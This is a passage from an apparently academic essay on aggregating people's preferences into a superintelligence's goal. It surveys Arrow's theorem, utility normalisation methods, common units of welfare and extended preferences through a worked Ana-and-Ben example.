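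Dropping independence lets the choice between two plans depend on which other plans are on the list. This looks milder, since almost all familiar voting methods for three or more options allow it. But a superintelligence could invent new plans indefinitely, and whoever decides which of them to list could reverse the choice between the original two without changing how anyone ranks them.

Even the Pareto condition can conflict with letting people decide private matters for themselves when they have preferences about one another's lives. In an example of Sen's from 1970, Lewd and Prude must decide who, if anyone, reads *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reading it ranks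 above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition turns the ranking into a cycle. To protect private decisions, a system must sometimes override a unanimous preference or disregard some of what people want for others.

### Utilities without a common unit

Utilities over gambles contain more information than rankings, but Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still applies to them if nothing relates one person's unit to another's. Nebel (2023) gives a short version of the argument in *Ethics without numbers*. Ana's zero and unit are arbitrary, so her 1 for W and 0 for Y could equally be 1,000 and 0, or 7.1 and 7. Changing the zero and unit can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. When a rule compares W with Y, independence limits it to those two numbers for each person. If the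 choice of zero and unit must not affect the result, the rule can use only the order of the two numbers, which the rankings already give.

Ana's 0.45 contains information about how X compares with gambles between W and Z, but independence excludes Z from a comparison of W with X. The specifier can give up independence and let each person's other options set the unit of that person's utility scale, or she can use another source for comparisons between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid Arrow's conclusion is to use richer information, including such comparisons.

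### False rankings

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 showed what can happen when people lie about them. If a rule accepts any submitted rankings, always picks a single winner, and has at least three possible winners, then unless it is a dictatorship, there is some situation in which somebody gets an outcome she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The Borda example is such a situation if the voter's original ranking was honest, because that ranking elects z and her altered ranking elects x, which she prefers.

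To benefit from lying about their rankings, voters need to know other people's rankings and, under some rules, do an impractical amount of computation. Capable AI systems could help them overcome both obstacles. If preferences fit on one line, as in Black's result, voters gain nothing by lying when the rule chooses the median voter's favourite.

If a system could read preferences directly, nobody could submit a false ballot, and the theorem would not apply in its usual form. Its mathematics would still matter, because it guarantees situations in which Ana, judged by her present ranking, would do better if she had a different one. She might then try to adopt that ranking, or a political party might try to instil it in its supporters. A system that only infers preferences from behaviour is in a weaker position, because people can behave strategically and, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed,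 even honest behaviour fits many different preferences. Reading preferences directly does not avoid Arrow's theorem, which already assumes that the rankings are true.

### What each kind of information permits

Sen's framework replaces rankings with utilities and specifies which changes to the numbers count as relabelling. An invariance condition requires the collective ranking to stay the same under all of those changes. The less that is comparable between people, the more changes count as relabelling, and the fewer rules satisfy the condition. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers in 1977 and Kevin Roberts in 1980 worked out many of the consequences. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each kind of rule to W and X. Where the result depends on a zero point, both people's utilities are set to zero at plan Z.

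| What is comparable between people | Relabelling that must not matter | Rules that survive | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rankings, or utilities over gambles) | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | Only dictatorships, under Arrow's other conditions | W if Ana is the dictator, X if Ben is |
| Levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Maximin and leximin | W if Ana is worse off under X than Ben is under W |
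| Differences | One multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each person | Weighted sums | X if λ exceeds 1.1 |
| A meaningful zero, but no common unit | A separate multiplier for each person | Products of positive utilities | W, by 0.5 to 0.45 |
| Levels, differences and a shared zero | One multiplier for everyone | Sums of transformed utilities, such as square roots | X if λ exceeds about 1.26 |

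Maximin is another name for the lowest-utility rule, and leximin breaks its ties by looking at the next worst off. Such rules are possible when utility levels can be compared between people, but so are rules that put the best off first. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that if a rule in this setting meets the stronger Pareto condition, treats people alike and ignores anyone the choice doesn't affect, it must give absolute priority to either the worst-off or the best-off person affected. When only differences are comparable, the plain sum is the only rule that treats people alike and meets the stronger Pareto condition.

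We can derive the row for products from an example. Suppose plan P gives Ana 0.8 and Ben 0.3, while plan Q gives Ana 0.4 and Ben 0.6. Both products are 0.24. The units are arbitrary, so we may divide Ana's utilities by 0.4 and Ben's by 0.3. P now gives Ana 2 and Ben 1, and Q gives Ana 1 and Ben 2. A rule that treats the two people alike must count these mirror images as equally good, and since we changed only the units, it must also count the original plans as equally good. The same steps work for any two plans with equal products. If P's product were higher, we could lower Ana's utility under P until the products matched. The lowered plan would tie with Q, and P is better than the lowered plan by the stronger Pareto condition, so P would be better than Q. Ranking by sums depends on the units, because P has the higher sum before the change, 1.1 to 1, but the sums are equal afterwards. Bargaining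 theorists use the product with each person's fallback as the zero.

Ranking options by the sum of the square roots of people's utilities requires the shared zero as well as comparable levels and differences. At λ = 1.2, W leads X by 1.775 to 1.766. Adding 1 to every utility preserves all comparisons of levels and differences, but X then leads by 2.687 to 2.679.

### Is a change of numbers only a relabelling?

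Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that theorists usually apply the invariance condition in a way that confuses a change of units with a real change in people's lives. Their example works well with life expectancy as the measure of welfare. Under plan x two people live 40 and 70 years, and under plan y they live 50 years each. The rule ranks plans by total years lived, unless somebody lives less than a minimum of 25 years, in which case it ranks them by the shortest life. It therefore ranks x above y, by 110 years to 100.

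Now suppose a disaster halves every lifespan. Plan x gives 20 and 35 years and plan y gives 25 each, so the rule picks y, because 20 is below the minimum. If we then measure in half-years, the numbers return to 40 and 70 against 50 and 50. Changing the unit should not change the choice, so the rule should still pick y. But before the disaster, the rule picked x for these same numbers. Sen's framework uses only the numbers, so it excludes this rule, although the rule is clear to anyone who knows the unit. Sen had pointed out in 1977 that the condition treats a doubling of everyone's welfare like a halving of the unit. To fix this, Morreau and Weymark include the scale among the rule's inputs. A specifier can then choose any rule that meets the other conditions on one scale, and convert it to the others.

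Nebel goes further by replacing the numbers with degrees of welfare themselves. He describes a rule that sets a level for each person, counts how many people each plan lifts above their levels, and breaks ties by deferring to people in a fixed order. The rule needs only individual rankings, is not a dictatorship and meets Arrow's other conditions. In Nebel's view, it also involves no comparison between people. Similarly, we can say that one object is hotter than boiling water and another is heavier than a kilogram without comparing heat with weight. Weighted sums can be defined in the same way. The specifier picks one gain for Ana and another for Ben, and declares that they count equally. λ is then part of the moral rule and doesn't depend on any claim that the two gains are the same size.

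Nebel also finds a gap in the argument for plain sums. Treating people alike means that swapping Ana's level with Ben's makes no difference, but the swap is meaningless if their levels are not comparable. If differences are comparable, we can instead require that swapping their gains makes no difference. But this stronger condition needs only the Pareto condition to yield the plain sum, so assuming it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The derivation of products has a similar weakness, because it swapped numbers in unrelated units.

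The best defence of invariance that Nebel considers is based on evidence. If two accounts of everyone's welfare differ only in that one doubles every amount, all the comparisons people can make are the same under both, so no observation could show which account is correct. If a rule ranked plans differently under the two, nobody could know the right ranking. Some philosophers go further and deny that such accounts differ at all, as some do for a universe in which every mass is doubled. Nebel answers that the right ranking may be partly unknowable, that a confident judgement about which plan is better could itself be evidence about welfare, and that two possibilities can differ even if we can't tell them apart. He grants that a theory without special levels is simpler, and preferable if all else is equal.

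Nebel can accept an unknowable ranking, but a specifier can't program one. She would have to supply a level for each of several billion people, and the outcome would depend on those levels. If Ana's is slightly below what X gives her and Ben's is slightly above what W gives him, X puts both people above their levels and W puts only Ana above hers, so the system picks X. Raising Ana's level above what X gives her produces a tie, which the fixed order then breaks. Levels tied to something that people share, such as freedom from constant pain, would function much like a comparison between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) defends a similar middle position, on which the old claim that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons is false when read narrowly but acceptable in a revised, broader form. Morreau and Weymark's objection is strongest where welfare is measured in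 a unit that anyone can identify, such as years of life. Preferences over gambles don't provide such a unit.

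## Setting a common scale from the preferences themselves

Preferences over gambles have no unit like the year of life, but we might get one from the shape of each person's utility function. We could measure how widely Ana's utilities spread across the plans, do the same for Ben, and treat the two spreads as equal. Economists and philosophers call this normalisation. It needs no information beyond the two utility functions, and it yields a definite λ. But it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the spread depends on plans other than the two we want to compare.

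### Six ways to scale Ana and Ben

To normalise, we choose a measure of spread, divide each person's utilities by their own spread, and add the results. If the spread is s_A for Ana and s_B for Ben, then λ = s_A/s_B. λ is above 1 when Ana's spread is larger than Ben's, because her utilities are divided by the larger number.

| What we make equal | Ana | Ben | λ | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
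| Mean minus minimum | 0.3625 | 0.5 | 0.73 | W |
| Range (maximum minus minimum) | 1 | 1 | 1 | W |
| Average gap between two plans | 0.575 | 0.5 | 1.15 | X |
| Variance (standard deviations shown) | 0.411 | 0.354 | 1.16 | X |
| Maximum minus mean | 0.6375 | 0.5 | 1.28 | X |
| Average distance from the median | 0.3625 | 0.25 | 1.45 | X |

X beats W when λ exceeds 1.1, so the choice of statistic determines which plan wins. Some of these statistics have a natural interpretation. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong interprets the range as the most a person would give up elsewhere to take the decision away from an enemy who would pick her worst option. The maximum minus the mean is the most she would give up to take the decision away from someone choosing at random. The variance has no interpretation of this kind.

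The choice also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose we add a plan V that gives Ana −1 and Ben 0.5. Nobody would choose V, since Ana and Ben both prefer X. But Ana's range is now 2, so range normalisation sets λ at 2, and X beats W by 2.45 to 2. Ana loses her favourite plan because something worse than Z has become possible for her. X also wins under the other five statistics once V is on the list, with λ between 1.8 and 2.5. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021), Arrow made this objection to range normalisation in 1951.

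### Giving each person an equal say

One response is to look for the statistic that is fairest to people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose a principle of equal say. They developed it mainly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and must weigh theories that have no common unit, but they expect their arguments to be relevant to comparisons between people as well. Under the principle, theories she finds equally credible should have equal influence on her decisions. Applied to a population, this means each person should have equal influence.

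Two of the six statistics, the maximum minus the mean and the mean minus the minimum, fail to give people equal say. Suppose one person finds nine of ten plans good and one terrible, while another finds nine poor and one wonderful. Their utility functions are mirror images, so equal say should give them the same weight. With utilities from 0 to 1, the maximum minus the mean is 0.1 for the first person and 0.9 for the second, so dividing by it gives the first person nine times the weight of the second. Dividing by the mean minus the minimum has the opposite bias.

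Equalising the ranges passes that test, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it because of another case. Sophie gives 1 per cent credence to a theory that forbids all lying. She gives the other 99 per cent to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If we equalise the ranges, one lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. When we combine people's preferences, someone who finds every plan either fine or intolerable would similarly outweigh people whose scales include remote extremes of happiness and suffering. Equalising the variance reduces this advantage.

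They also give two formal arguments. The first starts from the fact that a person who is indifferent between all plans has no influence on a sum, and measures a person's say by the distance of her utility function from indifference. Ana's utilities are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, (1, 0.45, 0, 0). The points with four equal coordinates represent indifference and form a line. The distance from Ana's point to that line is

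√Σ(uᵢ − m)²,

where m is the mean of her utilities. This comes to 0.823 for Ana and 0.707 for Ben, and the ratio is the 1.16 in the variance row. But the result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the differences along each coordinate, we get the distance from the median, and if we use only the largest difference, we get the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, though they don't think this settles the matter.

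Their other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we know nothing about what the rest of the population wants, and we add a tiny amount of weight to one person's utility function. The chance that this reverses the group's order of options A and B is proportional to the gap between her utilities for them. To make this chance equal for everyone, averaged over all pairs of options, we would scale the utility functions to have the same average gap. But she also gains more from a reversal when the gap is wider, so her expected gain, which is the chance multiplied by the gap, is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap is proportional to the variance of her utilities, so equalizing expected gains means equalizing variances.

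Only variance normalisation has support from both arguments, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour it for that reason, though the support depends on which version of each argument one finds most natural. The principle of equal say seems better suited to people than to theories. One objection they consider, that nobody can be unfair to a theory, does not apply when the weights belong to Ana and Ben. Another objection, that some people may have more at stake, still applies. Equal say is compatible with this, because it can be a rule of fairness that limits the influence of a "utility monster", even if that person's preferences really are strong enough to dominate any sum.

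### One decision or every possible decision

So far we have normalised within a single list of plans, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the narrow approach. It works poorly when the list is short. If W and X are the only plans, Ana's loss of 0.55 and Ben's gain of 0.5 both become 1, and the two plans tie. With two options, any narrow method can use only which one each person prefers, so it amounts to majority voting, and the cycle among Ana, Ben and Cara returns. Narrow methods also ignore how much more a decision matters to one person than to another. If Ben's life depends on the choice between two treatments and Ana slightly prefers the cheaper one, each preference still counts as one full unit.

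The broad approach normalises over every decision that might arise, so λ is the same for all of them. Pairwise comparisons therefore cannot form a cycle, and adding V to today's list changes nothing. But the system must compare the plans it is considering with every other option it might have had. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want to define the correct choice, whether or not anyone can calculate it. Someone specifying a superintelligence's goal, however, needs a definition that the system can at least approximate.

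To average over possible options, the broad approach also needs a probability for each one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would use the decision-maker's probabilities from before she had any evidence. If the probabilities changed as she learned, the weights would change too, and she could choose an option knowing that she would later wish she had rejected it. For a population, the approach must use the same probabilities to average everyone's utilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that this adds no new difficulty, because the preferences of people who disagree about probabilities already cannot be combined into coherent group preferences that respect the Pareto condition.

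The choice of probabilities still matters. The variance row in the table treats the four plans as equally likely. Suppose Z is listed twice, as two proposals that differ only in the colour of their ink. Ana's standard deviation becomes 0.395 and Ben's 0.374, so λ falls from 1.16 to 1.06 and the chosen plan changes from X to W. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that such copies affect every method he considers except the range. The methods he considers include all those in the table except the distance from the median.

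He is more worried about irrelevant distinctions between possible worlds. Suppose Ana cares only about what the system does if it rains, and Ben only about what it does if it stays dry. Rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the two people's utilities have equal variances, so λ is 1. We then divide the dry case in two, by whether a distant star looks slightly redder or bluer than expected, and let the system choose separately in each. If all of its possible policies count as equally likely, good and bad choices in the two dry cases partly cancel. Ben's standard deviation falls by a factor of √2, and λ rises to 1.41, although neither person cares about the star. A specifier who used the variance would have to decide which of an unlimited number of possible distinctions between worlds count.

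### The case for the range

These problems make the range, the crudest statistic, look better. Armstrong, who worked on the question with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that no method was clearly superior in every way, but that the range had surprisingly good formal properties. It is the same for a utility function and its reverse, and copies and irrelevant distinctions don't affect it. Armstrong worries, though, that its dependence on the worst outcome might open the system to extortion.

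Adding up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 is known as relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over gambles. Arrow's independence condition prevents the group's ranking from depending on how strongly people prefer one option to another, and their main change is to remove that restriction. The paper opens by quoting an argument for this change. If comparisons between people must rest on preferences alone, we can learn that one person's preference between two options is stronger than another's only from how both people compare those options with further ones. A rule that ignores the further options therefore cannot take into account whose preference is stronger.

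Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, studied whether a rule can use strength of preference and still ignore unused options. They assume that the individuals and the group all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. Independence means that the group's preferences over gambles among a given set of outcomes depend only on people's preferences over gambles among those outcomes. They also require continuity, so that a small change in people's preferences makes only a small change in the group's. Any rule that meets these requirements and Arrow's other conditions, apart from non-dictatorship, makes somebody a dictator. This conclusion no longer follows if continuity is dropped.

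For a specifier, losing continuity is worse than losing independence. Ana's utility for X could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, and a discontinuous rule could give the group sharply different preferences for two values that no interviewer could tell apart. A continuous rule still switches from W to X at some point, but the two plans have equal scores there, so a mistake near that point loses little by the group's own measure. Range normalisation is continuous almost everywhere but lacks independence, which is why V could change the outcome. Its one discontinuity is between someone with the faintest preference, who gets a full scale from 0 to 1, and someone with no preference, who gets no influence.

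Other derivations of relative utilitarianism start from Harsanyi's conditions, which already lead to a weighted sum, and add something to fix the weights. Karni and Weymark add a condition of impartiality for cases where two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo place conditions on the rate at which a planner trades one person's chance of getting her favourite option instead of her worst against the same kind of chance for someone else. These results show what a person is committed to if they accept the range as a common scale. They are less likely to persuade someone who doubts that the gap between best and worst means the same for everyone, because Börgers and Choo build their comparison on that gap.

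Fleurbaey and Zuber review this dispute. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 with the case of a rich person and a poor person who face small gambles over a dollar. If those gambles are the only options being compared, the scale counts the dollar equally for both people. Defenders reply that the scale treats people's best options as equal out of fairness, and isn't meant to measure how much people enjoy them. That answers the objection that the scale is factually wrong, but it does not seem obviously fair to ignore the difference between a rich person's dollar and a poor person's.

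Fleurbaey and Zuber add a problem about attitudes to risk. Suppose one person is neutral towards risk, with utility proportional to her consumption, and another is cautious, with utility proportional to its square root. If both scales run from 0 to 1 and the highest possible consumption is 100, an extra unit adds more to the cautious person's utility when both consume less than 25, and less when both consume more. If the highest possible consumption rises to 400, that threshold rises to 100. If both people consume 50, priority for help would then pass from the neutral person to the cautious one because somebody else might become richer than was possible before. A superintelligence would presumably raise the maximum a great deal. And if people always want more and there is no limit to what they could have, the range has no upper end.

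Their own proposal fixes the scale at the poverty line. It gives everyone's utility function the same level and slope there, so an extra unit of consumption counts equally for all people at the line. If people are risk-averse, anyone below the line then has priority over anyone above it, and changing the highest possible consumption makes no difference. The proposal avoids the trouble with extremes, but it needs a good that everyone wants and a judgement about where poverty begins, neither of which comes from the utility functions.

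### A unit made from changes in the world

The poverty line suggests another approach, taking the unit from a change in people's circumstances. Luce and Raiffa complained that we have no "outside thing" that two people could both measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to supply one in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*.

Their simplest case is money. Suppose each person's utility is the amount of money she has plus some function of her other goods. An extra t dollars then raises everyone's utility by exactly t, and the dollar serves as a common unit. Caradonna and Raines generalise the dollar to any family of transformations φₜ, where φₜ(x) is the outcome x with t more units of an abstract good. Adding nothing must leave an outcome unchanged, and adding s units and then t units must be the same as adding s + t at once. The transformation is a unit for a person's utility function u if

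u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every feasible t. People's utilities are comparable, on this definition, when one transformation is a unit for all of them. Caradonna and Raines prove that the earlier result for comparable differences, which singled out the plain sum, still holds when a common unit of this kind supplies the comparisons.

When the outcomes are gambles, we can build such a transformation by moving probability from one plan to another. For each percentage point moved from Z to W, Ana gains 0.01 and Ben gains 0.005. If we treat that shift as one unit for each of them, Ben's utilities must count double, so λ is 2 and X wins. If we move probability from Z to X instead, Ana gains 0.0045 per point and Ben gains 0.01, so λ is 0.45 and W wins. The person who gains less from the chosen shift gets more weight. For any positive λ, we can find a shift that justifies it for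 Ana and Ben.

A unit of the abstract good could instead multiply a gamble's probability of avoiding Z, the worst plan for both people, by a fixed factor. Doubling that probability doubles each person's expected utility above Z, which always raises its logarithm by the same amount. The logarithms are then the comparable utilities, and ranking plans by their sum is the same as ranking them by the product of the original utilities above Z. This is the product rule derived earlier, which economists call the Nash social welfare function, and it ranks W highest.

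The two kinds of change can also be combined by adding a constant to each person's utilities before multiplying them. For instance, adding 1 to Ana's utilities and 0.5 to Ben's makes X the better plan, with a product of 2.175 against 2.

Caradonna and Raines prove that in a sufficiently varied population of people who maximise expected utility, every common unit leads to a weighted sum as in Harsanyi's theorem, to the Nash function, or to one of the mixtures. Relative utilitarianism is the weighted sum we get when everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and the unit is a shift of probability from the worst to the best.

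Critics of adding expected utilities have long asked why we should add these numbers rather than their cubes or some other transformation that represents the same ranking of gambles. In a varied population, Caradonna and Raines can reply that expected utilities, suitably scaled, share a unit, while their cubes do not. Their theory also limits the weights. With four plans, three numbers describe any shift of probability, and those three numbers fix everyone's weights, even in a population of a million.

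However, it doesn't select one unit. Caradonna and Raines say that when several units exist, choosing between them requires further economic or moral considerations. They also don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel. With a common unit, a planner can consistently treat the numbers as amounts of one thing, but a planner who picks a different unit can be just as consistent. The choice between W and X in the case of Ana and Ben therefore remains unsettled.

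The theorem about varied populations applies only when there are more people than independent ways to vary the gamble, so four plans require at least four people. A superintelligence could distinguish far more outcomes than there are people alive, so the specifier would first have to group outcomes into broad classes, and the grouping would affect the result. A common unit must also be something everybody wants more of. If one person's preferences were the exact reverse of Ana's, no change could benefit both, and the whole population would have no common unit.

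Money does not always provide a common scale either. Economists sometimes measure welfare by the income that would leave a person equally well off at some fixed set of prices. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. The sum of these incomes is higher under one reform, while the sum of properly comparable utilities is higher under the other. Although the incomes are all in dollars, no single transformation of outcomes raises all three by the same amount.

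A specifier could choose a shift in advance, such as the one from Z to W, and use it for every decision. Adding V would then leave λ at 2. The rule would still violate independence in Schmeidler and Kalai's sense, because it would depend on people's preferences about Z and W even when the system was choosing between two other plans. This seems less bad than letting each new option change the scale. But λ would depend heavily on the choice of reference plans, and anyone who knew how Ana and Ben felt about W and Z could pick the plans to get the λ they wanted.

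### Exaggeration and irrelevant wishes

A scale that depends on people's preferences gives them a reason to misstate those preferences. Under range normalisation, W narrowly beats X when Ana and Ben are honest. If Ben claims that W is worth 0 to him instead of 0.5, X wins by 1.45 to 1. Ana can respond by claiming that X is worth 0 to her, and the plans then tie at 1 each. The scores no longer show how strongly each person prefers one plan to the other, so the method has become a simple vote. Demski (2020), in *Comparing Utilities*, suggests that this happens generally. The best strategy is probably to pick a threshold, then give every option above it the top score and every option below it the bottom score. Voting theorists call a system with only those two scores approval voting.

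Variance normalisation discourages exaggeration, because pushing scores to the extremes increases the variance and so shrinks the person's whole scale. In the simplest case, a person knows nothing about what others will report. Her scores affect the chance that her report changes the outcome, and her true utilities determine how much she benefits, so her expected gain is roughly proportional to Σ rᵢuᵢ. Here rᵢ is the score she reports for option i and uᵢ is her true utility, both measured from their averages. Variance normalisation fixes the sum of the squared scores, so this total is largest when her scores are proportional to her true utilities, and she does best by reporting honestly. If a rule fixes only the range, the total is largest when every score is at one end or the other.

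This defence works only if Ana doesn't know Ben's utilities. Here she does, and she also knows that the real contest is between W and X. With honest reports, variance normalisation gives λ = 1.16 and selects plan X. If she claims that X is worth 0 to her, her variance rises and λ increases to 1.22, which works against her. But W now beats X by 1.61 to 1.22, so she still gains by lying.

Demski states the condition as everyone having the same beliefs about how likely the outcomes are. He reports a warning from the voting theorist Jameson Quinn that voters' beliefs differ widely in practice, and that this leads to particularly harmful strategic voting. Demski came to think that range normalisation was probably better in practice, because approval voting works reasonably well even when people vote strategically. That judgement is based on experience with elections, where voters know far less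 about one another than they might if advanced AI systems advised them.

An honest person can also lose influence because of a wish unrelated to the decision. Suppose Dan has the same preferences as Ben about the four plans, but also wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd. He cares ten times as much about this as about getting the best plan rather than the worst. If we normalise by range over all conceivable outcomes, Dan's range is 11 times Ben's, so his views about the plans get one eleventh of the weight of Ben's. Normalising by variance reduces his influence even more, because his standard deviation is about 14 times Ben's if odd and even are equally likely.

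Dan could get his influence back by hiding the wish or learning not to care. People who want very little, by contrast, have an advantage, because their whole scale is concentrated on the few things they care about. This is true even if what they care about is somebody else's misfortune.

One remedy is to normalise only over what the system can bring about, as Armstrong does by measuring the expected utility of each policy the system could follow. If no policy affects the number of stars, Dan's wish adds the same amount to every policy's expected utility, so it doesn't affect the range or the variance. He then has exactly as much influence as Ben. But this protection fails once the system is powerful enough to destroy a single star, because it can then make the number odd or even, and Dan's opinion of the four plans loses most of its weight again.

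## Comparing people by evidence about their minds

Dan lost influence because a scale built from preferences counts his wish about the stars, even if fulfilling it would make no difference to how his life goes. A specifier who finds this absurd probably thinks that each plan matters to each person to some definite degree, and that evidence about their minds could reveal that degree.

### What the comparison is about

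Most economists since the 1930s have doubted that anyone could have such evidence. The doubt goes back to Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, and the usual argument for it is that nobody can see into another person's mind. If so, the claim that Ben gains more than Ana loses is a value judgement rather than a finding. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that Robbins thought such judgements had no scientific content but acknowledged their important role in economics.

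In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a problem that would remain even if we could see into people's minds. He examined the theory that a person's welfare is the satisfaction of her preferences, where a preference is satisfied when the world is as she wants it, whatever she feels. On this theory, a utility is only a position on one person's scale. If the scale only ranks options, we can compare people who are at the very top or bottom of their scales, but not people in between, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. Counting the options below each person's position doesn't help, because splitting one option into two changes the count.

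Hausman argued that if people have von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions with a highest and a lowest value, there is exactly one correct way to compare them, which is to run everyone's scale from 0 to 1, as in range normalisation. If Ana and Ben are both at the bottom, the world doesn't satisfy either's preferences to any extent, so neither can be lower than the other. He didn't defend this scale on grounds of fairness. The scale must cover everything a person has conceived of, which may be far more than the four plans. If the gap between Ana's best and worst plans is half of her full scale, and the gap between Ben's is a quarter of his, λ is 0.5 and W wins.

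Hausman granted that this is implausible as an account of who is better off. Someone good at imagining bliss would count as worse off than a less imaginative neighbour in the same circumstances. He took this as a reason to reject the theory that how well off people are is a matter of how closely the world matches what they want.

If utility means felt happiness, there is something to measure, because Ana's pleasure and Ben's would be states of the same kind in two brains. Greaves and Lederman (2016) note in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that someone who equates well-being with pleasure could base comparisons on how similar the brain states are. Choices alone would still not be enough, because two people can make identical choices, like the two holidaymakers who both named 3/4, while one feels far more than the other. An observer would need evidence about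 the feelings themselves, which may be very hard to get.

However, the specifier set out to aggregate preferences, not happiness. Ana may prefer a plan that makes her less happy, perhaps for her children's sake. The specifier could use felt intensity to set λ and still rank the plans by her preferences, but would have to explain why a feeling should determine the weight of a preference that isn't about feelings.

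### Would you rather be Ana or Ben?

John Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow tried to compare people using only preferences. Someone who prefers plan W to plan X may also prefer being Ana under W to being Ben under X. Philosophers call this second kind of preference an extended preference. It ranks pairs, each made up of a plan and the person whose life one would lead under it, including that person's tastes.

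We ask a judge to rank the pairs, and gambles between them, and construct one utility function for all eight in the usual way. Suppose she thinks Z is equally bad for both people, and assigns 0 to Z and 1 to being Ben in X. She is indifferent between being Ana in W for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of being Ben in X and a 20 per cent chance of Z, so being Ana in W is worth 0.8. Ana's scale is therefore 0.8 times as long as Ben's, which makes λ 1/0.8, or 1.25, and X wins. If the judge also accepts Ana's and Ben's own utilities, we can compare levels too. Being Ana in X is worth 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.36, and being Ben in W is worth 0.5, so Ana in X is worse off than Ben in W.

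Greaves and Lederman argue that Ana can prefer being Ben even if she could not possibly be him, because such preferences are no stranger than beliefs about oneself. A shopper can see spilled sugar and believe that somebody is making a mess, without realising that he himself is doing it. Any theory that explains what he learns when he finds out can also explain what it means to prefer being Ben. Ana can have this preference while knowing who she is, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she is ill.

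A more serious problem is that judges may disagree. If another judge required a 95 per cent chance of being Ben in X, λ would be about 1.05 and W would be chosen instead. One person may prefer a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, while another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi argued that genes and upbringing caused both preferences, and that if we included those causes in the description of each life, everyone would rank the lives the same way.

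In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) rejects arguments of this type and concludes that preferences alone cannot support comparisons between people. He says Harsanyi confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In an example that Greaves and Lederman borrow from Broome, Olga values understanding above money and Neil does the opposite. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's, and Neil would not. Adding upbringing to the description of each life gives Olga one more thing to evaluate, but she still evaluates it with the values her own upbringing gave her.

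Olga may think so little of a banker's tastes that she would want them frustrated if she had them. If Ana and Ben think this way about each other's tastes, the comparisons can form a circle. Suppose each prefers W to Z for their own life, but both think it better to be Ana in Z than Ben in W, and better to be Ben in Z than Ana in W. If we respect each person's preference about their own life and the judgments they share, then Ana in W is better off than Ana in Z, Ana in Z is better off than Ben in W, Ben in W is better off than Ben in Z, and Ben in Z is better off than Ana in W.

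Greaves and Lederman think every way out is unattractive. A defender of the method could let the comparisons override what people prefer for their own lives, but that gives up the theory she wanted to save. She could instead hold that rational, informed people never prefer the worse of two lives. That avoids the circularity, but if rational people still disagree about two lives, neither life can be better than the other, and they can't be equally good. However large the country, one rational person who thought education made a life worse would stop us from saying that more education makes a life better.

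Finally, she could require everyone's informed preferences to match the facts about which lives are better. Everyone then agrees by definition. But what Robert would prefer with full information now depends on whether Sarah exists, because he has to agree with her. The definition is also circular, since a better life is one that rational people prefer, and people are rational only if they prefer better lives.

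A specifier who wants a usable λ, not a theory of welfare, might accept the disagreement and record a range, here from 1.05 to 1.25. If she wants one number, she must aggregate the judges' rankings, and she again faces the problem behind Arrow's theorem. In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman recommend looking for rules that violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hausman's objection still applies. A judge who would rather be Ben because she thinks he is better off must have had some reason other than that preference for thinking so, and the specifier needs that reason.

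### Counting the steps a person can notice

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increment of pleasure a person can notice as a unit of welfare. He took it as a first principle that these increments count equally, whoever has them. Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can detect a just-noticeable difference, and usually define it as one she identifies correctly 75 per cent of the time. One extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, for example, is too small a difference to taste.

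Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, apply the idea to choices. A person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) is greater than her threshold δ. If the two utilities differ by δ or less, she is indifferent. Given a row of cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, she may be indifferent between each cup and the next but prefer the last cup to the first. The number of thresholds between two options therefore measures the strength of her preference, and we can find that number from her choices without offering her any gambles.

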